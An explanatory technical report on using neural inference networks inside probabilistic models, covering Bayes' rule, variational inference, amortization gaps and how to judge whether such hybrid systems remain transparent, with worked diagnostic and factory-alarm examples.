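# Neural networks inside probabilistic models: judging whether the system is still transparent

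## Probabilistic models, inference and the networks that speed it up

A probabilistic model is a mathematical description of how data arise, including the role of chance. It includes quantities that nobody observes directly, such as a disease or the position of an object behind a wall. It assigns a probability to each value these quantities might take and to each observation they might produce. Doctors, astronomers and engineers use such models to reason backwards, from a symptom to a disease or from an image to the objects in it. This reasoning is called inference. It is usually much harder than writing down the model, and since about 2013 researchers have increasingly used neural networks to do it.

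### Bayes' rule on a small case

Write z for the hidden variables and x for the observed data. A generative model is a joint probability over both, and it normally comes as a product of two factors:

p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x | z)

The prior, p(z), is the probability of each hidden state before anyone has looked at the data. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of the data if that hidden state were the true one. Inference asks for the posterior, p(z | x), the probability of the hidden state given the data, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

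p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x)

The denominator is the evidence, the total probability that the model gives to the observed data. It is the sum of p(x, z) over every possible z.

An invented model has two diseases, A and B, and a patient who coughs. Disease A has a prior probability of 10% and disease B has one of 2%, and the two occur independently. A by itself causes a cough with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.9, and causes outside the model with probability 0.05. The cough is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so the likelihood of a cough if the patient has A but not B is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

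| Diseases present | Prior | Likelihood of the cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.882 | 0.050 | 0.0441 | 38.8% |
| A only | 0.098 | 0.525 | 0.0515 | 45.2% |
| B only | 0.018 | 0.905 | 0.0163 | 14.3% |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.0019 | 1.7% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.1137, the evidence, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. The cough raises the probability of A from 10% to 46.9% and that of B from 2% to 16.0%. Anyone who doubts the 16.0% can trace it to five stated numbers and dispute any of them.

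The two diseases are independent in the model, but become dependent once we know the patient has a cough. Among coughing patients, 3.6% of those with A also have B, compared with 27.0% of those without A. When A accounts for the cough, there is less reason to suspect B. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it causes problems for the approximations below.

### Why the sum is out of reach

A table of every combination of two yes-or-no causes has four rows, and each additional cause doubles the number of rows. Twenty causes produce 1,048,576 rows, which a computer can still work through, but sixty produce more than a quintillion.

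Real models go well past sixty. The QMR-DT network, a model for medical diagnosis, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings by the same rule as the cough example, which gives roughly 2^600 combinations of diseases. An exact algorithm tailored to this network avoids listing them all, but its work doubles with each additional positive finding. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011; first published in 1999) puts the practical limit at around 20 positive findings. Its difficult test cases had a median of 36, and it estimates that the exact algorithm would have needed 50 years on average with the computers of the time. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more findings.

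When the hidden variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which is often no easier to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of a model that sorts data points into clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is a sum of integrals that are each easy to compute, but there is one for every way of assigning points to clusters, which makes about 7 × 10^23 integrals for fifty points and three clusters.

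Exact inference is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every model as models grow. Approximate inference is NP-hard too, but Jaakkola and Jordan warned against concluding that the two are equally hard in practice. They noted that engineers cannot solve most problems in fluid mechanics exactly, yet approximate methods serve them well. Still, nobody could compute exactly what QMR-DT implied for its hard cases, even though it is about as readable as a model of that size can be.

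### Two classical remedies

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, replaces the sum with a random walk. The walk moves between hidden states under rules that make the time it spends at each state proportional, in the long run, to that state's posterior probability. In the common versions, the rules need only ratios of joint probabilities, so the evidence cancels. For example, to decide on a move from "neither" to "A only", the algorithm only has to compare 0.0515 with 0.0441. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions q(z), and an optimizer looks for the member closest to the posterior.

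"Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Draw a hidden state from q, ask how many times more probable it is under q than under the posterior, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. As a formula, with the sum running over all values of z:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) · log [ q(z) / p(z | x) ]

The result is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The formula contains the posterior, and therefore the unknown evidence, but the evidence only adds the same constant for every q, so the optimization can omit it.

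A popular simple family treats the hidden variables as independent. Suppose q gives A and B their correct individual probabilities, 46.9% and 16.0%, but ignores the link between them. It then gives a patient a 7.5% probability of having both diseases, but the true probability is 1.7%. The divergence from q to the posterior is 0.076, using natural logarithms. The measure is not symmetric, and the divergence from the posterior to q is 0.058.

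Because the average is taken over draws from q, the penalty is heavy where q puts probability on states that are nearly impossible under the posterior, and light where q misses states that are possible under it. Approximations fitted this way therefore tend to be too narrow, and Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior. MCMC is guaranteed to produce exact samples in the limit of an infinitely long run. Variational inference has no such guarantee, but it tends to be faster. Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference on a billion text documents behind a search engine.

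Both methods start from nothing each time. A second patient with nearly the same findings costs as much computation as the first.

### Paying for inference in advance

Amortized inference avoids repeating the full computation for each new dataset. A network is trained once, on many cases, to return an approximate posterior for any new data in a single pass. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing means spreading a cost over time. For example, if MCMC took ten minutes per patient and training took a hundred hours, the network would save time overall after about 600 patients, and each later patient would add almost no computing time.

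The scheme predates its name and was already used in the Helmholtz machine of 1995, a layered neural network with two separate sets of connections. Generative connections run from hidden causes down to data, and recognition connections run from data up to causes. The wake-sleep algorithm, from the same year, trains the two sets in alternation. In the wake phase, the recognition connections produce a guess at the causes of real data, and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections to better reproduce the data from that guess. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce invented data whose causes are known, so the algorithm can adjust the recognition connections to recover them.

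Two weaknesses were clear from the start. The recognition connections are trained on data the model generates, which early in training looks little like real data. They also treat the units within a layer as independent given the layer below, so they cannot represent explaining away.

The term "amortized inference" came from research on reasoning. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, already used it for algorithms that do computation upfront so that they can then answer a wide range of queries quickly. Later work usually cites Gershman and Goodman (2014), *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, which is about people and contains no neural network. They called the standard algorithms "memoryless" and argued that human reasoning is not. In their first experiment, 146 participants judged which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given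 that an officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior did and 0.3 if not. One question contained another as a sub-problem. When participants saw the sub-problem first, their answers to it correlated with their answers to the larger question at 0.28; when they saw it afterwards, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, participants answered faster after the sub-problem. The effect is modest (a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation), and participants seem to have reused stored answers to particular questions. A trained network has to do more, because it must also produce answers for new data.

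### Encoder and decoder

The version that spread through machine learning is the variational autoencoder. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it to fit models whose evidence and posterior are both intractable, on data sets too large to run a sampling loop for every data point. The encoder, q(z | x), takes a data point such as an image and returns a distribution, described by a mean and a spread, for each of a list of hidden numbers. The program draws values from those distributions, and the decoder, p(x | z), turns the values into a probability distribution over images. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise a lower bound on the evidence.

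Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed much the same method at the same time. They described their recognition model as a form of amortized inference, citing Gershman and Goodman. They also reported that they had to add noise to the recognition model during training, because without it the model could not give accurate inferences for unseen data points. An inference network that does well on its training data can therefore still be inaccurate on new data.

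A variational autoencoder is a poor example of a readable model because its decoder is a neural network, like its encoder. Its hidden variables have no predefined meaning, and no parameter in the decoder corresponds to "disease B causes a cough with probability 0.9". But an encoder works just as well with a handwritten model. That case is more interesting for transparency because only the inference is neural.

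The network that does this job has several names in the literature. *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (Webb, Goliński and colleagues, 2017) lists "inference network", "recognition model", "probabilistic encoder" and "guide program", and uses "inference network".

### Probabilistic programs and their guides

The fourth of those names comes from probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program is ordinary code with one added command that draws a random value and another that conditions on an observation. Running the code forward generates data, so the program is a generative model. General-purpose software can do the inference.

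*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) introduces the idea with a short program in WebPPL, a probabilistic language embedded in JavaScript. A hidden variable is true with probability 0.75. A measurement has mean 2 if the variable is true and mean 0 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The measured value is 0.5, which is closer to 0 than to 2, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the variable is true from 0.75 to 0.525.

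Their system pairs such a program with a second one, the guide. The guide makes the same random choices in the same order, but it takes the data as input and draws each choice from a different distribution, whose parameters a neural network can compute. Training tunes the network until draws from the guide roughly follow the model program's posterior. Deep probabilistic programming languages are built around this pairing. A person writes the model in code, and a network inside the guide performs approximate inference on it.

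For the toy program, the paper sets the guide's probability to 0.475 by hand and describes that value as the true posterior, but it is actually the probability that the variable is false. The error is harmless here because any reader can redo the arithmetic. A guide for a real model, however, has many network weights and no short calculation to check them against.

A guide's structure matters as well as its weights. If separate networks compute the probabilities of A and B from the cough alone, the guide treats the diseases as independent and gives the same 7.5% as before, however large the networks are. Webb and colleagues make the general point that a common shortcut, reversing the model's arrows, builds in independences that the posterior lacks, and that even unlimited network capacity does not correct the error. In the cough example, letting the second choice depend on the first solves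 the problem. A guide that draws A with probability 46.9%, and then B with probability 3.6% or 27.0% depending on whether A is present, reproduces the posterior exactly. Ritchie and colleagues allow for guides of this kind, in which each network also receives the choices made so far.

Amortized inference is now a common tool in statistics. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, point to climate modelling, astrophysics and genomics, where analysts may face thousands or millions of inference problems with limited computing resources. They add that accuracy and stability fall when the process that generates the data differs from the training conditions.

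An inference network can stop matching its model even when nothing in the world changes. Suppose a physician reads the cough model, decides that disease B causes a cough with probability 0.3 and not 0.9, and corrects the entry. The posterior probability of B drops from 16.0% to 7.2%, but a network trained on the old model still returns 16.0% until someone retrains it. The corrected model allows a limited check, because p(x, z) is easy to compute for any single hidden state the network proposes, and importance weights use this value. But the physician has read the model, while the number on the screen came from the network, so it is unclear how much understanding the model helps anyone understand that number.

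## What a readable model promises, and how to find the part that decides

The physician who corrected the cough model can read every number in it, yet cannot get from those numbers to the 16.0% on the screen. Whether such a system counts as transparent depends on what a person needs to be able to do with it. There are three questions to ask:

- Can a person read the model's variables, links and probabilities, and check them?
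- Given some data, can a person work out what the model implies?
- Given an input, can a person tell in advance what the system will do?

A model is transparent if a person can read and check it. A system is transparent only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The person may use a computer to work something out, as long as they understand the method it follows.

Even without a neural network, a model can be readable while its implications are too hard to compute, as with QMR-DT on its hard cases. Modelers often add a neural network because they would otherwise have no answer.

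Prediction can also be too demanding a test. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behaviour is generally to run it in the exact environment in question. If that is right, nobody will forecast a year of such an agent's behaviour by reading its parts. The question above is narrower, because the input is given and only the next action has to be predicted. The essay also concedes that coarse models might make robust predictions of limited scope.

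### From a readable model to a predictable action

The argument "the model is readable, so we can understand what the system does" relies on four premises, and a different kind of neural part can break each one.

| Premise | Neural part that can break it |
|---|---|
| A person can read all the probabilities that the system uses. | A network that computes some of the model's probabilities, or a surrogate that replaces its likelihood |
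| The observed values that enter the model are what their labels say they are. | A perception network that turns raw sensor data into those values |
| The system's conclusions are the ones the model implies for those values. | An inference network whose answer nothing corrects |
| The system acts on its conclusions by a rule that a person can read. | A policy network that chooses the action |

If all four premises hold, the action results from applying a known rule to a posterior that follows from a readable model and known inputs. Anyone can then predict the action for an input that has not occurred yet by doing the same calculation. If one premise fails, the prediction can be wrong even if the other three hold.

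The table omits networks that only make proposals, because the generative model reweights or rejects those proposals afterwards. Later sections describe the limits of this protection.

None of the premises requires the model to be true. A transparent system with a wrong model makes mistakes, but a person can predict them and trace them to the number that caused them.

### A machine that stops when it should run

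An invented factory machine has a fault on 1% of shifts. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and with probability 0.05 if there is none. The control system computes the probability of a fault and shuts the machine down if it exceeds 0.25. On one shift the alarm sounds. Bayes' rule gives:

P(fault, alarm) = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0090

P(no fault, alarm) = 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

P(fault | alarm) = 0.0090 / (0.0090 + 0.0495) = 0.154

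Since 0.154 is below the 0.25 threshold, the machine should keep running. But suppose the developers have installed an inference network that outputs 0.60, and the system uses that output unchanged. The machine then shuts down. A person could read every number in the model, as well as the shutdown rule, and still wrongly predict that the machine would keep running.

The answer of 0.60 would be correct for a different model, one in which the machine had a fault on 7.7% of shifts or false alarms occurred with probability 0.006. Neither number was written down, so nobody had a chance to object to it.

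A threshold of 0.25 makes sense if running with a fault costs four times as much as a shutdown, say 40,000 against 10,000. After an alarm, keeping the machine running costs 6,154 on average and stopping it costs 10,000, so the network's error wastes an average of 3,846 per alarm. Over 10,000 shifts, the model predicts an average of 585 alarms, of which 495 are false, and the network stops the machine for all 585.

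The exact system never stops the machine for an alarm, so it lets the machine keep running during the 90 real faults that set off alarms. A manager who finds that reckless can argue about the relative costs, because stopping for an alarm is worthwhile only if running with a fault costs more than 6.5 times as much as a shutdown. The manager can't challenge the network's 0.60 in this way.

### How much work the labels do

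In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth disputes the assumption made so far in this report that people can read probabilistic models. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of them can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would compute exactly the same results, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about.

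Wentworth takes interpretability to be the task of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. He argues that a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He adds that a familiar label can make people think they know what a node means, whereas with a neural network it is at least obvious that we don't know what the parts mean.

The machine model is open to this objection. The posterior would still be 0.154 if "fault" were renamed "node 7". If the engineer who estimated the 1% had only cracked bearings in mind, but the maintenance crew takes "fault" to mean any departure from specification, the crew will misinterpret the posterior and won't be able to detect the mistake from the calculation.

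Several commenters replied that the labels in a handwritten system are tied to things outside it. "Season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. The counter-reply was that variables in large human-written programs also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. Both points seem partly right, but an inspector can check the "sprinkler" variable against the valve sensor and has no similar place to start with an unlabelled neuron.

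#### A difference of degree

One commenter thought most of the optimism about probabilistic models came from two distinctions. The first is whether people engineered the model, or at least trained its pieces on separate local tasks, rather than optimizing the whole for accuracy. The second is whether the system has separate parts for the generative model, inference and planning, or was trained end to end. If most of the computation goes into inference and planning, the model can be smaller and use simpler concepts than a neural network of equal performance. The commenter expected these differences to let developers scale a system further before it became catastrophically misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its designers did not intend.

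The reply was that this is true as a matter of quantity, but that the central problem, matching internal parts to the world, is basically the same for both kinds of system. The two sides then agreed that the difference is mostly one of degree when the probabilistic model is learned. That agreement does not cover handwritten models, but the commenter thought that refusing to learn the model would probably become a serious handicap.

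Separate inference and planning are slow, but developers can recover some of the speed by distilling them into a faster neural network trained to imitate their results. The same comment includes a warning that this probably helps only up to a point and "reintroduces some alignment issues". Distilling inference is a form of amortized inference, so the warning applies directly to the systems in question.

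According to another argument in the thread, it would be major progress to discover that a neural network was running a known algorithm for Bayesian inference on some large probabilistic model, even if the model's variables remained obscure. Anyone who runs such an algorithm directly on a probabilistic model already knows which algorithm is running. Using an inference network loses that knowledge, because the network skips what a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the "step-by-step reasoning process", which a person could have followed.

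#### Structure, names and size

Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming and is now an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore, joined the thread and distinguished structural interpretability from naming interpretability (*All of xuan's Comments + Replies*). A model has structural interpretability if people can follow how its parts fit together, and naming interpretability if the parts also have informative names. Programs that a computer writes from data often lack good names, but in most of the applications Xuan knew of, their structure is understandable because people designed the space of programs that the computer searches. One example was a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that describes a series of measurements with a short program, from which an analyst can tell whether the series is likely to be periodic, follow a linear trend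 or change abruptly at some point. Xuan hoped that language models, which researchers were already using to make obscure code readable, would supply the missing names.

Steve Byrnes, replying to Xuan, doubted that either kind would survive at scale. He accepted that a small model of handwritten characters has understandable structure. But he expected researchers to eventually build a generative model of the whole world, containing everything from "tires are usually black" to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated, and he saw no way to attach English labels to all the intuitions in it. He agreed that deep networks would be even worse, but he found both alarming.

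Another participant, Gwern, proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Xuan answered with three large symbolic models: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan image-rendering software, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no one person understands the whole of any of these, but they are useful and far more interpretable than learned neural models. Byrnes agreed that Gwern had exaggerated, and would have said instead that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. The examples show only that a large model can be interpretable. Human engineers wrote all three, and Xuan conceded that programs that write such models automatically were still at an early stage.

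A later commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a deep network needs 5,000, the program is obviously more interpretable. But if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, a person can interpret neither, and making the model a thousand times smaller hardly helps. The commenter thought the post's point was true and important but its title was too strong. Another participant doubted that large savings in parameters are common. They thought such savings occur when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

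*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for building a standalone world model with no agent acting on it, takes a more hopeful view of very large models. The plan is to compress a huge and varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. People understand a body in terms of its organs, and an organ in terms of its cells. If the world has this layered structure, the shortest description should have it too, and each step in it should be simple given the previous ones. Reading the description would then be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. This is still a plan, and its author reports only preliminary ideas for one of the three subproblems, how to cut the data into suitable samples.

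There is also steady pressure to add neural parts to a model that started out readable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, another forum essay, describes the choice of whether to allow neural modules when searching for symbolic programs. Favouring readability slightly leaves the result about as messy as before, and favouring it strongly severely impairs the system. A related technique, sparsity, forces most of a network's connections to zero. The essay estimates that achieving a useful amount of sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times the training compute.

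For anyone judging a particular system, size settles much of this dispute. A model with a few dozen handwritten parameters and a sensor for each observed variable is readable in every sense the participants cared about. Wentworth's objection becomes serious once a computer has learned the variables, or once there are too many for anyone to check. But the factory machine has only three parameters and still did the opposite of what its model implied. Nearly all of the dispute is about reading the model and connecting it to the world. Whether the system's conclusions and actions follow from the model is a separate question, which can be tested without understanding every label.

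### Following the path from input to action

The test begins with one real input and follows it through the system.

1. Write down, in order, every quantity that the system computes between the raw input and the action.
2. Beside each quantity, note whether a written rule, a calculation with the model or a neural network produces it.
3. Label each network by the role it plays.
4. Replace one network with an exact or slower method, leave everything else alone, and run the same input again. Compare the quantity that the network produced as well as the final action.

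Six labels cover the neural parts in this kind of system.

| Label | What the network produces | What to put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Candidate values that the model later reweights or accepts | A simple proposal with many more draws |
| Uncorrected answer | A posterior that the system uses as it stands | The exact sum, or a long MCMC run |
| Surrogate | A likelihood or a simulated result | The original likelihood or simulator |
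| Conditional distribution | Some of the model's own probabilities | A table estimated from counts |
| Perception | Values of the observed variables | A person's reading of the same sensor data |
| Policy | An action | A planner that uses the world model |

The label for an inference network depends on how the program uses its output, not on the network's architecture. A network that returns 0.60 is making a proposal if the program then compares its draws with the model's joint probabilities, and giving an uncorrected answer if the number goes directly to the shutdown rule. "Neural-assisted Bayesian inference" describes both designs, so an inspector has to read the code that uses the output.

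In the factory, the path runs from the alarm to the probability of a fault, the comparison with the 0.25 threshold, and the action. The only network on this path supplies the probability, and nothing corrects its output. Replacing the network with Bayes' rule changes the probability from 0.60 to 0.154 and the action from stopping to running, so the network determined the action. If the network had given 0.20, the action would have been the same with either method. Comparing the probabilities would still have revealed an error, which would change the action if someone lowered the threshold to 0.18.

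Testing on randomly chosen inputs can miss a network's errors. Suppose the network is accurate when the alarm is silent, where the exact probability of a fault is 0.1%. The error then appears only on shifts with an alarm, which have a probability of 5.85% under the model. An inspector who tests 20 random shifts has a 30% chance of seeing no alarm and concluding that the network is harmless. With 50 shifts, the chance is still 5%. Here the inspector can test both possible inputs. A real system has too many inputs to test them all, so the test set should deliberately include rare inputs and cases close to the threshold.

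Replacing one part at a time can also mislead when errors cancel. Suppose a second network now makes the shutdown decision and stops the machine only when the reported probability exceeds 0.70.

| Probability of a fault | Shutdown decision | Action after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network: 0.60 | Network: above 0.70 | Run |
| Exact: 0.154 | Network: above 0.70 | Run |
| Network: 0.60 | Written rule: above 0.25 | Stop |
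| Exact: 0.154 | Written rule: above 0.25 | Run |

The fully neural system takes the right action here, but for the wrong reasons. Replacing only the inference network doesn't change the action, so that network looks harmless, and replacing only the decision network makes the system worse. The decision network's error would show on another input for which the inference network correctly reported 0.65, because the written rule would stop the machine and the decision network would let it run. An inspector who has also recorded the intermediate values can catch both errors from the single alarm.

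Some networks have no exact replacement. A network that computes the model's own probabilities is part of the model, so replacing it with a table of counts produces a rival model. If the action then changes, that shows only that the choice between the two models matters. A person who reads the sensor data in a network's place can also make mistakes. For a model like QMR-DT, the exact sum is infeasible to compute, and MCMC is exact only in the limit, so even a long run can be wrong. If the run disagrees with the network, the inspector should repeat it from other starting points before concluding that the network is wrong.

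A quicker check is to edit the readable model and watch the action. Lowering the machine's fault rate in the model from 1% to 0.01% reduces the exact probability after an alarm to 0.18%, far below the threshold. If the machine still stops, it is not using the edited fault rate. If the action changes, the fault rate has some influence on it, but the system may still respond by the wrong amount.

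## How training with an encoder changes the model that is learned

In the factory example, people specified the fault rate and the alarm probabilities, and the network was used only for inference from them. Often such numbers are unknown, so developers learn them from data, usually while training the inference network towards the same objective. An error in the network can then change the model itself.

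### The evidence lower bound

A model that fits well gives the observed data a high probability, so training should raise the evidence p(x), or equivalently its logarithm. The evidence is usually too expensive to compute, but an inference network provides a substitute. For every hidden state z that is possible given the data, p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x). Take logarithms, add and subtract log q(z | x), and average over states drawn from q:

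log p(x) = Σ q(z | x) · log [ p(x, z) / q(z | x) ] + Σ q(z | x) · log [ q(z | x) / p(z | x) ]

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which is never negative. The first sum therefore cannot exceed the log evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains only q and the joint probability, so a program can estimate it by drawing states from q.

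When the factory alarm sounds, the evidence is 0.0090 + 0.0495 = 0.0585, and its natural logarithm is −2.839. The network reports a fault with probability 0.60, which gives:

ELBO = 0.60 · log(0.0090 / 0.60) + 0.40 · log(0.0495 / 0.40) = −3.356

The bound is 0.517 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) below the log-likelihood, which is the divergence from the network's estimate to the true posterior of 0.154. Joint training allows an optimizer to close such a gap either by correcting the network or by moving the model's posterior towards the network's estimate.

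### Two sources of error

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) splits the shortfall into two parts. For a given data point, let q* be the best distribution in the family the encoder can output.

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ log p(x) − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ]

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because the variational family may not contain the posterior. The second is the amortization gap, the extra loss from using a shared network instead of optimizing q for each data point.

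The factory network can output any probability between 0 and 1, so its approximation gap is zero and the whole 0.517 is amortization gap. In the cough example, most of the shortfall is approximation gap. The answer that treated the two diseases as independent, with correct individual probabilities, fell short by 0.076, and the best possible independent answer still falls short by 0.066. That best answer gives disease B a probability of 11.0% instead of the true 16.0%, because lowering B's probability reduces the weight on the nearly impossible state "both". Training on the ELBO would therefore pull a network that treats the diseases as independent away from the correct probability for B.

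Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs reduced to three bits per pixel (CIFAR). They optimized q separately for each of 1,000 training images from MNIST, 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR, and estimated the log evidence by slow sampling. They trained each model once with a Gaussian family that treats the hidden variables as independent, and once with a more flexible family.

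| Data | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 with the Gaussian family. In a related test, however, a larger encoder overfitted and did worse on held-out images than a model with a flexible family. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the networks are tiny by current standards and the share of error due to amortization depends on the architecture.

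The amortization gap is still an active research problem. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces one gap to an encoder that averages its inputs, which loses information about their spread. With n data points, the gap shrank roughly as n^−0.81, and a richer summary of the inputs improved this to n^−1.75. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) use a second network to adjust the encoder's weights for each input, still in a single pass. They prove that this cannot lower the best attainable ELBO, but note that training may not reach it. They also report higher ELBOs on held-out images, but the decoder was being trained too, so this result alone does not show whether inference or the model improved. In a synthetic test with the decoder fixed to the true one, the posterior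 approximations became more accurate, which is clearer evidence that inference improved.

A small amortization gap can still matter for the learned parameters. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) studies convergence for a class of statistical models with both shared and individual effects. In these models, a persistent gap leaves a residual error that grows with the square root of the gap, so dividing the gap by four only halves the error it contributes.

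### When no network can match case-by-case inference

Making the network larger does not always close the amortization gap. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a network can do as well as fitting a separate distribution to each data point. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so it can do this only if identical data points have the same best-fitting distribution.

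They prove that, in general, this holds only for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each data point has its own hidden variable and depends only on that variable and on parameters shared by the whole dataset. In one example, each observation is a shared constant plus a multiple of its own hidden variable plus noise. The best estimate of the hidden variable is proportional to the difference between the observation and the average of all observations. That average is the same for every data point, so the network only has to learn three numbers, even for 10,000 observations: the slope and intercept of a straight line, and a constant variance.

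The condition fails when faults persist. Suppose a fault on one shift lasts into the next with probability 0.9, and a new one starts with probability 0.01. If the alarm sounds on the second shift, the probability of a fault is 0.76 if it also sounded on the first shift and 0.17 if it did not. A network that sees only the current alarm must output the same probability in both cases.

Giving the network a wider input sometimes closes the gap. Margossian and Blei simulated a series in which each hidden variable depends on the previous observation. A network with four units per layer closed the gap when it received the current and previous observations, but one with 20 units that received only the current observation did not. In hidden Markov models, each hidden state depends on the one before it, as in the persistent-fault example. Every observation can therefore affect every hidden state, and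 by a different amount, so no partial window is enough in general. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian processes, which model smooth functions. In both cases, only a network that reads the whole dataset could match the separate fits, and Margossian and Blei do not count that as amortization.

Their standard of comparison is an approximation that treats the hidden variables as independent, so a network that meets it can still have a large approximation gap. As an informal check, they suggest running a few optimization steps on individual data points after training to see whether the ELBO rises. If it does, the network may be too limited, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. If it does not, the result is less informative, because improvement on a hard problem can take many steps.

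### The decoder adapts to the encoder

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, write the training objective as the log evidence minus a penalty. The penalty is the smallest average divergence the encoder can achieve from the model's posteriors. Among models that fit the data equally well, training therefore favours those whose posteriors the encoder can match most closely. It also favours a model that fits somewhat worse if the penalty falls by more than the log evidence does.

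Suppose the factory's developers have records of alarms but not of confirmed faults. They freeze the network, which gives a fault probability of 60% after an alarm and 0.1% when there is no alarm, and use an optimizer to find the values of the model's three numbers that maximize the ELBO.

| Quantity | Original model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Probability of an alarm if there is a fault | 0.900 | 0.972 |
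| Probability of an alarm if there is none | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Share of shifts with an alarm | 5.85% | 5.85% |
| Probability of a fault after an alarm | 0.154 | 0.60 |

The learned model predicts alarms exactly as well as the original, and its gap is zero because its posterior now equals the network's output. An inspector who replaces the network with Bayes' rule will also get 0.60 and conclude that the network is accurate. Only evidence from outside the training data, such as repair records, would show that the fault rate is wrong. If the network were also trained, its output and the model's posterior would come to agree, but alarm records alone give no reason for the learned fault rate to be 1%.

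Training with an encoder can leave the model's predictions of the data correct, but it can also make them worse. *The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) shows this with a hidden number z that produces an observation near z². A large observation could come from either the positive or the negative root, so the posterior has two peaks, but the encoder could only return a Gaussian, which has one. The decoder could represent any cubic polynomial, including z², but joint training produced a mostly linear function. Someone who read the learned formula would conclude that the observation rises steadily with z, which is false for every negative z.

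A more flexible encoder was not enough to solve the problem here. Premkumar and Lucioni replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which can represent very complex distributions. The diffusion model captured the symmetry between positive and negative z, but its output was still nearly Gaussian.

Cremer and colleagues had already measured the effect on images. In an MNIST model trained with the Gaussian family, the best Gaussian for each image fell 1.43 nats short of the log evidence, compared with 24.60 nats in a model trained with the flexible family. The decoder trained with the Gaussian family had therefore learned posteriors that a Gaussian could fit. The 24.60 figure came from a run that at first gave little weight to keeping q spread out, and without that schedule the gap was only 2.73 nats. More powerful decoders adapted more easily to a Gaussian encoder, with an approximation gap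 of 1.63 nats for a decoder with four hidden layers and 3.90 for one with none. A handwritten model with a few learned numbers has less room to adapt, but the factory model adapted with only three.

Shu and colleagues see a benefit in the encoder's influence on the learned model. When they restricted the encoder by adding noise to its input during training, the average log evidence on MNIST test images rose from −86.93 to −86.46, and the total inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34. The restriction is useful to anyone who wants good predictions, but it is a source of bias for anyone who reads the learned parameters as facts about the world.

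#### Encoders that see only part of the data

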